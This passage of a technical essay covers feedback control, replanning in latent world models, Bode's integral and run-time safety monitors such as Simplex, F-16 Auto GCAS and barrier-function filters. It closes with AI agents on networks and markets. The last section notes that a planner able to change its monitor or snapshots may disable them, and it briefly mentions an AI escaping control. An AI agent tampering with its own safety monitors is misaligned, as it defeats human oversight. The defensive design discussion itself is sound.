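In the example with θ fixed at 2, the model's slope is too high by 1 everywhere, so λ = −1. The corrected profit peaks at u = 1, and the plant reaches its optimum in one step. The model still predicts the wrong output there. As *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) points out, the method does not learn a better model of the plant.

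If the plant has limits that depend on its outputs, such as a maximum temperature, the engineer also corrects the predicted value and slope of each limit. The main guarantee, reviewed in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François and colleagues, 2016), is that if the procedure converges, the point it reaches satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the real plant, including its limits.

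Convergence depends on the curvature of the model's profit. Near an optimum with no active limits, each round multiplies the distance to it by

1 − (true curvature / model curvature)

which is the gain example again, with a ratio of curvatures in place of g. The procedure diverges if the true profit bends more than twice as sharply as the model's. If the model's profit bends the wrong way, it has no maximum to move to. Engineers therefore usually take only part of each computed step, as with κ. Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme*, conclude that the method is a form of feedback on the plant's slope, for which a model needs the right kind of curvature more than accurate predictions.

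#### Two experiments

They illustrate this with a kite that flew figures of eight on a 35-meter line. The aim was to maximize the pull on the line. The model was too simple to do this on its own, so the optimizer measured how the pull changed with the height and curvature of the path. Because the wind was gusty, it averaged each measurement over seven loops. The average pull rose from about 80 to 135 kilograms, then fell back to about 80 when the kite returned to a fixed path at the end.

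Their other experiment, on a commercial fuel cell, needed no slopes. The most efficient operating point was always where four limits met, so the controller only had to correct the predicted values of the limited quantities, which it did every five minutes. At an output of one kilowatt, electrical efficiency rose from about 55% to 64%. The controller still relied on the model to determine which four limits mattered, since these changed with the power demand.

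Chachuat and colleagues explain why correcting the limits usually comes first. When errors in the model's parameters are small, leaving a limit uncorrected reduces performance in proportion to the error and may make operation unsafe, while leaving the remaining slopes uncorrected reduces performance only in proportion to the square of the error.

#### The cost of measuring slopes

The number of experiments needed to measure the slopes grows with the number of inputs. A plan of 25 actions with two components each has 50 inputs, so testing them one at a time would take 50 extra runs from the same starting state for every correction. Marchetti and colleagues' review describes a variant that measures slopes only in the few directions where model errors matter most. When it converges, it guarantees an optimum only in those directions.

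Like the trust-region method, modifier adaptation therefore suits tasks that repeat. *Modifier-Adaptation for Real-Time Optimal Periodic Operation* (2023) extends it from steady operation to periodic motion.

### What replanning adds to latent world models

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how much replanning contributes to the success of two released models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. Each episode lasted 30 steps. The agent either executed one plan to the end or replanned after every five steps. The small search scored 320 candidates per plan, and the standard one scored 9,000. The table gives success rates for JEPA-WM in percent, over 144 episodes:

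| Task | Candidates per plan | One plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 320 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| PushT | 320 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| PushT | 9,000 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall | 320 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| Wall | 9,000 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

Replanning raised success in every row, but it also ran the search six times per episode. On PointMaze, replanning with 1,920 candidates in total did better than a single plan with 9,000, so the extra search cannot explain the gain and the new observations must have helped.

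On PushT, the extra search that comes with replanning explains all of its benefit. Zhang and Li gave a single plan the same 1,920 candidates that replanning spread over six searches with fresh observations. The single plan succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, and replanning succeeded in 52.

Another of their measurements suggests why the tasks differ. They executed the candidates from the last round of the small search and scored the real final images instead of the predicted ones. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means choosing no better than chance, JEPA-WM's score on PointMaze improved from 0.61 with predicted images to 0.06 with real ones. On PushT it improved only from 0.58 to 0.53. The problem on PointMaze was mainly in predicting the ball's position, which a new observation corrects. On PushT, the latent distance to the goal was a poor guide for the block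 even with real images, so the problem remains after a new observation.

### How replanning hides bad plans

With replanning, JEPA-WM solved about 90% of PointMaze episodes at both search budgets, even though it often ranked a bad plan highest. In the small search, the final candidates included a successful plan in 130 of 144 episodes, but the top-ranked candidate succeeded in only 81. After the standard search, the top-ranked candidate succeeded 76% of the time, about the same as a randomly chosen final candidate (77%).

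The agent can still succeed because it executes only the first sixth of a bad plan before it observes the result and searches again. An adversarial plan may also begin with good actions. Many such plans therefore count as successes on a benchmark that allows replanning. This is a fair measure of the whole agent, but it does not show how the agent would do if it had to replan less often or could not undo a mistake.

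Zhang and Li recommend reporting the success rate of a single plan and a direct measure of ranking alongside the usual figure. The ranking measure cannot replace the success rate. They trained two versions of a new cost for PointMaze that ranked a fixed set of candidates better, but when the planner used them, success fell from 33 of 48 episodes to 28 and 27. For a fair comparison, the single plan should get as much total search as all the replanned ones combined.

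#### Replanning only when needed

Replanning at every step is expensive with a large model. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, keep executing the current plan until the observed state differs from the predicted one by more than a tolerance

ε = ε₀ · exp(−αd) · exp(−βL)

Here d is the recent average of that difference, and L estimates how strongly the state responds to actions. The tolerance shrinks when predictions have been poor or when small actions have large effects, as near the hinge of a door. A fixed schedule cannot adapt to either condition. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, the loss from reusing a plan for m steps can grow exponentially with m if the plant amplifies errors.

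On a physical robot arm, the method succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, against 34 with replanning at every step, and used over 80% fewer model queries. With the latent planner TD-MPC2, it saved 54.5% of queries on 30 simulated tasks at nearly the same average score. Blurred or noisy images reduced the savings because they looked like prediction errors and triggered needless replanning. Failing to detect a real error is more dangerous, because the robot carries on with an obsolete plan. This can happen if, for example, a cup slips and the monitored features do not show it.

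### Errors that feedback cannot repair

Feedback controls the measured value, which may differ from the quantity the designer cares about. If a sensor reads 0.1 too high, the controller in the gain example will bring the reading to exactly 1 and the true output to 0.9. A latent world model has the same problem when its encoder discards a detail that matters, or when the wrong scene is closer to the goal in latent space than the right one. The agent can then replan at every step and still end up in the wrong place.

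Suppose each measurement in the gain example arrives one step late. If the controller compares it with the prediction for the moment it was taken, the only effect is that correction takes twice as long. If the controller instead compares it with the newest prediction, the largest tolerable gain falls from 2 to 1, so even a model with the correct gain produces an oscillation that never dies out.

Planning time adds to the delay. According to Zhang and Li, planning with the video-trained model V-JEPA 2-AC on a real robot takes about 16 seconds per action. A simulator usually pauses while the planner runs, but in the real world a rolling ball keeps moving during that time.

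Some errors cause damage before the controller can correct them. Suppose any output above 1.2 breaks the object in the gripper. If g is 1.5, the first output is 1.5, and the object breaks before feedback can bring later outputs toward 1. Modifier adaptation can also violate the plant's limits before it reaches the optimum. The designer has to leave a margin for the first error, as tube MPC does, or begin with actions small enough to be harmless whatever the gain.

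An unstable plant can also reach a state from which no controller can recover. Take x′ = 1.5x + u, with the action u limited to between −1 and 1. From x = 1.9, the strongest correction lowers the state to 1.85, and the controller can recover. From x = 2.1, the state rises to 2.15 even with the strongest correction, and no controller can stop it from growing.

### Bode's integral

Even where feedback works, it has a price. Let |S| be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at a given frequency. Below 1, feedback suppresses the disturbance, and above 1, it makes the disturbance worse. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, showed that for a stable linear loop with one input and one output,

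∫ ln|S| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes)

over all frequencies, provided that the response falls off fast enough at high frequency. The unstable modes are those of the plant and controller before the loop is closed. If there are none, the right-hand side is zero, so suppression in one frequency range requires an equal amount of amplification elsewhere.

Suppose a controller reduces all disturbances below 1 radian per second to a tenth of their original size. If it can spread the resulting amplification evenly between 1 and 10 radians per second, disturbances in that range grow by only 29%. If the hardware responds reliably only up to 3 radians per second, disturbances between 1 and 3 more than triple.

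In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can only move it somewhere else. With more powerful optimization, the designer digs deeper and piles the dirt higher. The integral holds for every linear controller, however it was designed.

### The X-29 and the X-59

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, so unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds that a small deviation could grow at a rate of 6 per second, about as fast as a 30-centimeter stick falls over. In the published lecture, Stein (2003) derives the smallest possible peak of |S| from three numbers: the growth rate p, the frequency Ω₁ up to which the aircraft must respond well, and the frequency Ω up to which the hardware behaves predictably. Bode's integral gives

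smallest peak = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ω]

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ω = 40, the peak is about 1.7. A controller built to this shape had a phase margin of 35 degrees, while the military standard required 45. Several design teams had failed to find a better controller, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. Stein's rule of thumb is that Ω should be at least ten times p.

He estimates that a digital controller needs two to three samples per radian, so a planner that takes 16 seconds per action has an Ω of at most about 0.03. The rule of thumb would limit it to controlling instabilities that take more than five minutes to grow by a factor of e. It would need a quicker controller beneath it to handle faster ones.

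Limits on how fast the actuators can move reduce Ω further for large motions. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, small commands gave a normal response, but slightly larger ones drove the control surfaces to their maximum rate and the aircraft diverged. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, also unstable, crashed on landing in February 1989. Stein notes that press reports blamed control laws that became unstable at such a limit. Rate limits protect a stable plant from a bad plan, but they can prevent the controller from recovering an unstable plant.

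NASA engineer Jared Grauer rechecked this analysis for the supersonic X-59 aircraft. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, he confirms the value of 40 for the X-29 but attributes it mainly to the actuators in combination with the control law, which had raised Ω from about 25. Stein had attributed it to airframe bending and the computer's sampling rate. The integral still holds, but Ω depends on the control law as well as the hardware.

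The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a growth rate of up to 3.1 per second. It is not much easier to control, because its structure begins to vibrate at about 33 radians per second, roughly half the frequency for the X-29. With Ω set to 25 from knowledge of the hardware, the smallest peak at that growth rate is between 1.5 and 2.2, depending on Ω₁. The trend that Grauer fitted to 203 detailed models of the aircraft gives about 2.7.

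But the gain and phase margins were adequate when Grauer calculated them directly from those models. He concludes that Stein's calculation explains why a design is difficult but is too imprecise to set its limits. He recommends setting those limits with direct margin calculations and randomized simulations.

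## Monitors, fallback controllers and guarantees in operation

If a model error can cause irreversible damage, such as a collision, before replanning corrects it, the agent needs a second system that takes control in time. Engineers call this run-time assurance. It lets the planner act only while a simpler, trusted controller could still recover, but it does not make the planner itself more reliable.

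### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, possibly a neural planner that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the plant. A backup controller provides a simple response, such as braking, and need not be able to do the task. A monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the plant safe, and a switch transfers control to the backup just before it would lose that ability.

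A plant can be within all its limits and still be beyond recovery. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The monitor therefore has to keep the plant in the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the backup can hold it within its limits indefinitely.

For a cart whose backup is to brake, one decision cycle looks like this:

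1. The sensors measure the cart's position and speed, and the planner proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state in which that action would leave the cart at the next cycle.
3. It simulates the backup controller from that predicted state until the cart stands still.
4. If the simulated cart stops before the wall, the switch sends the planner's action to the motors.
5. Otherwise, the switch discards the action and the cart brakes.

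Braking in the last step works because the cart's current state passed the same test one cycle earlier. This requires the cart to start in a recoverable state and the monitor's predictions to be right. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common precaution of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin based on how far the state can move in one time step.

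The monitor needs accurate predictions for only one simple controller, while a planner's model must be accurate for thousands of candidate plans. Engineers can test that controller thoroughly in advance, and as Hobbs and colleagues point out, they don't have to repeat the verification when the planner changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for controllers built on large pretrained networks.

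### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness or their bearings. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex design with the pilot as the primary controller. On the F-16, its backup is a single maneuver that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the maneuver's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path, plus a buffer, would touch the ground, the system flies the maneuver and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

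In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, presumably as of a later date. These counts don't measure the system's success rate, but AFRL also states that it can prevent 98% of these accidents.

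The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots dived toward the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

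The system also depends on its inputs, which AFRL says include GPS and the terrain database. A wrong position or a ridge missing from the database could therefore make it fail. With a faulty navigation unit, it might even roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore checks its supporting systems and does not act if one has failed.

### Control barrier functions

Switching from the planner to full braking is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gradual correction instead. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the recoverable states and negative elsewhere. The filter accepts an action only if

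dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. At the edge of the set h is zero, so the action must not lower it. Farther inside, h may fall, but by no more than a fraction α of its value per second, so it can approach zero without crossing it.

Take a cart at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v, that can brake at up to 2 m/s². It needs v²/4 meters to stop, so

h = d − v²/4

The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at the rate of the acceleration u. Inserting both into the inequality gives

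u ≤ 2(αh/v − 1)

For a speed of 2 m/s and α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 (full braking) |

The filter applies the allowed action closest to the planner's. If the planner outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the cart accelerates at that rate at 5 meters, coasts at 3 meters and brakes gently at 2 meters. With a larger α, the filter would intervene later and more sharply.

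Full braking satisfies the inequality in every recoverable state, so the filter always has an input to apply. A control barrier function must guarantee that such an input exists. For complicated plants, the hard part is finding a function that does this and still leaves the planner enough freedom to choose its actions.

The guarantee also relies on an accurate value for the braking strength. If worn brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², the cart in the last row needs 1.25 meters to stop and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. A robust version requires the inequality to hold for every plant in an uncertainty set, so here the engineer would compute h with the weakest braking in the set.

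### Filters that always keep a backup plan

A predictive safety filter does not require finding h. At every step, it looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the planner's action, stays within all limits and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. If it finds one, the plant executes the first action and the filter stores the rest. If it doesn't, the plant continues with the plan stored at the previous step, as *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) explains.

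*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that the final set can be small and simple, because planning toward it enlarges the region in which the agent may act. This planning requires computation during operation. For linear plants with simple limits, the search for a backup plan is a standard problem that solvers handle reliably, but for nonlinear plants it is nonconvex, so a solver can miss a plan that exists.

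An unverified controller can supply the backup plan, as long as the filter checks each plan before relying on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves this and applies it to simulated groups of F-16s. Neural networks steered the aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably did not collide.

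Such proofs hold for the model used in the check. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from that model can make a predictive filter fail, because the plant may reach a state from which no permitted plan exists. They add a second optimization that always has a solution because it tolerates violations of the limits. It steers the plant back to states where the ordinary filter works.

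### When the filter uses the planner's model

If the filter checks plans with the same learned model that the planner uses, one error can cause both to fail. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a gripper will hold a glass. The planner chooses the grasp because of this error, and the filter approves it for the same reason. A predictive filter adds another risk because it searches for a backup plan, and may find one that works only in the model. A fixed maneuver like the F-16's pull-up gives an optimizer much less to exploit.

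Designers accept this risk because some hazards are hard to write down as equations. Nobody has a formula for "the tower of blocks is about to fall", but people can label images of it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for latent states showing a failure. They then compute a safety value

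V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}

where f is the world model. The value is the lowest margin that the robot will reach if it takes the safest actions from now on. If the margins along that route are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, V is 0.3. When the predicted next state has a value below a threshold, the robot takes the safest action instead of the proposed one. With 544 numbers in the latent state, an exact solution is out of reach, so reinforcement learning approximates V on rollouts in the world model. The value therefore inherits that model's errors.

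*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example of a world model wrongly predicting a safe outcome. A simulated car had to avoid a region that did not appear in the training data. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, the next predicted image showed the car somewhere else, in a safe place. A safety filter trained on such rollouts learns that driving into the region is harmless.

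UNISafe counts high ensemble disagreement as a failure, so the robot learns to avoid unfamiliar transitions in advance. The disagreement threshold comes from held-out recordings and keeps false alarms rare on familiar data, but it does not limit how many errors the ensemble misses.

In one test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top one landed on the bottom one. The results over 1,000 random starts, in percent, were:

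| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| UNISafe with a simpler disagreement measure | 54 | 18 | 28 |

The ordinary latent filter prevented about a quarter of the failures, and UNISafe prevented half. The simpler measure also reacted to ordinary randomness in the task, so it interrupted the arm too often. A failure rate of 20% is still far too high for use near people.

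Unfamiliar situations are also hard to recognize from the predicted state alone, because the model tends to turn them into familiar-looking predictions, as in Dreamer's rollouts. In a test with the simulated car, a filter based on the familiarity of the predicted latent state identified only 56% of the unsafe states. Measuring the familiarity of the current latent state and action together raised this to 87%, and ensemble disagreement reached 95%.

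A designer can make the filter less dependent on the planner's model. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three ways to use safety labels: training a classifier on the existing latent state, adding the labels to the world model's training loss, and training a separate encoder only on safety. A separate encoder can keep details that the planner's encoder discards, but it does not correct the predicted dynamics, which need a separate check.

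### Checking predictions against observations

A world model can predict the same future for a plant it describes correctly and one it does not. No score computed from that prediction can tell the two plants apart, but the next observation can, because it comes from the plant. This also explains why scores based on predicted trajectories did little better than chance at identifying adversarial plans.

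Comparing two outputs of the same model does not reliably reveal the model's errors. Cao and Bansal tested a filter called ACoFi, which becomes more cautious when its safety value differs from the target used to train that value. After their simulated car entered the slippery zone, the difference stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed. The value and its target were both wrong because they came from a model trained without data from the zone. Only the observed prediction error revealed the change.

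In their 480 runs on a physical arm, UNISafe and the filter based on observed errors both prevented many failures when the arm threw the tomato with unusual force, because the action was unfamiliar. When the camera images arrived late, every action looked normal and the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold, although the predictions were wrong. Checking both disagreement and observed errors works best, because disagreement can warn of an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it, while a change in the plant shows up only in observations.

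Other monitors apply the same comparison. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares predictions of the next few states and rewards with later measurements and treats an unusual error as a sign that conditions have changed. Check-VLA, one of several monitors surveyed in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), checks a robot's actions against a separate world model that stays fixed. If this reference model were updated continuously, it would learn to predict the faulty plant and the alarm would stop going off. *FARM* (2026) instead trains a small detector to recognize signs of failure in a world model's internal states, which requires labeled examples of failure.

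A monitor has to balance speed against false alarms. Suppose the error normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, independently at each step, and a fault raises the average by 1. An alarm set at three standard deviations has only a 2.3% chance of catching the fault on each reading, or 31% within 16 readings. Averaging the 16 readings first reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, and the same three-deviation rule then catches the fault 84% of the time. At 15 readings a second, however, the average takes about a second to collect, and a cart moving at 2 m/s travels about two meters in that time.

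Comparing the predicted latent state with the observed one comes too late if the first error is fatal, and it can also miss errors. In Cao and Bansal's model, the encoder receives the prediction as well as the new image, so the "observed" latent state may be biased toward the predicted one. Where sensors directly measure quantities such as joint positions, comparing predictions with those measurements avoids this problem.

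### Proving safety relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of high-risk AI to prove it is safe before anyone uses it. Their scheme has three components: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model or a bound on the probability that it fails to. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules, and the world model would cover the road, the weather and other people's behavior.

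Here, "world model" covers much more than a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. Most latent and video models are trained black-box simulators, which reach only level 1 out of 5. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. At level 4, a formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of physical law.

One objection is that the proof holds only for plants that the model covers. If the model assumes that a cart can brake at 2 m/s², even a flawless proof does not guarantee that a cart with worn brakes will stop in time. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, and give three replies.

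They first answer that the world model should include its own uncertainty, for instance as a set of possible behaviors for each person, all of which the proof must cover. This is robust design again, and it depends just as much on the choice of set. They also give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

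(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second for eight hours would need an ε of about 7 in a billion to reach 99%. The value of ε also has to hold for the actions the agent actually chooses, and a planner tends to choose actions for which the model is wrong.

The second reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, someone must be able to model its world well enough. This argument has some force against scenarios in which a very capable AI escapes control, but it does not help with a robot that breaks things because its model is poor. It also does not show that people could understand or verify the accurate model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behavior.

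Their third reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most persuasive of the three, because engineers can test an explicit assumption and monitor it during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitoring, with a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state if observations contradict the world model. They also suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In operation, the proposal relies on a monitor and a fallback much like those of the Simplex architecture.

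Better automated proving reduces the effort of verification but doesn't make the world model more accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic simplification that a verifier can analyze, and cites early work that measures the error between such a simplification and the environment.

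### Where a fallback exists

Many machines have a safe condition that engineers can define and test. A warehouse robot can stop, and a quadcopter can land. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft can move to an orbit that keeps it away from other spacecraft.

Cutting the power is often not enough to make a system safe. A self-driving car on a highway needs a controller that steers it to the side of the road. A robot arm that stops while tilting a pan of hot oil keeps pouring, and an unstable aircraft needs control at every moment. Engineers therefore have to build and test a fallback controller for these cases, including from the awkward states in which a failing planner may leave the plant.

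For an agent that acts on markets or computer networks, a safe condition may not exist. Suppose a trading agent has sold borrowed shares at $100 each and then stops. If the price rises to $150, it has lost $50 a share, and it can close the position only by buying at whatever price others demand. An agent that stops halfway through changing the passwords on 1,000 servers may lock out the people who have to repair them, and it cannot recall a file it has already sent. The recoverable set also depends on how other traders, programs and attackers respond. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write accurate enough models by hand of systems as complex as the world economy.

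Designers can sometimes create a fallback by restricting what the agent may do. On a network, the agent can work on a copy, with a snapshot that engineers have practiced restoring. In a market, a cap on the size of each position can keep the cost of closing it tolerable even after a large price jump. The agent must not have permission to change the monitor or the snapshots, since a planner that can change them may find a plan that scores well because it disables them. For some actions, such as publishing data or making a final payment, there is no tested way to undo the result. The monitor then has no fallback to switch to, so a person or a fixed rule that does not rely on the agent's world model has to check the action before it is taken.
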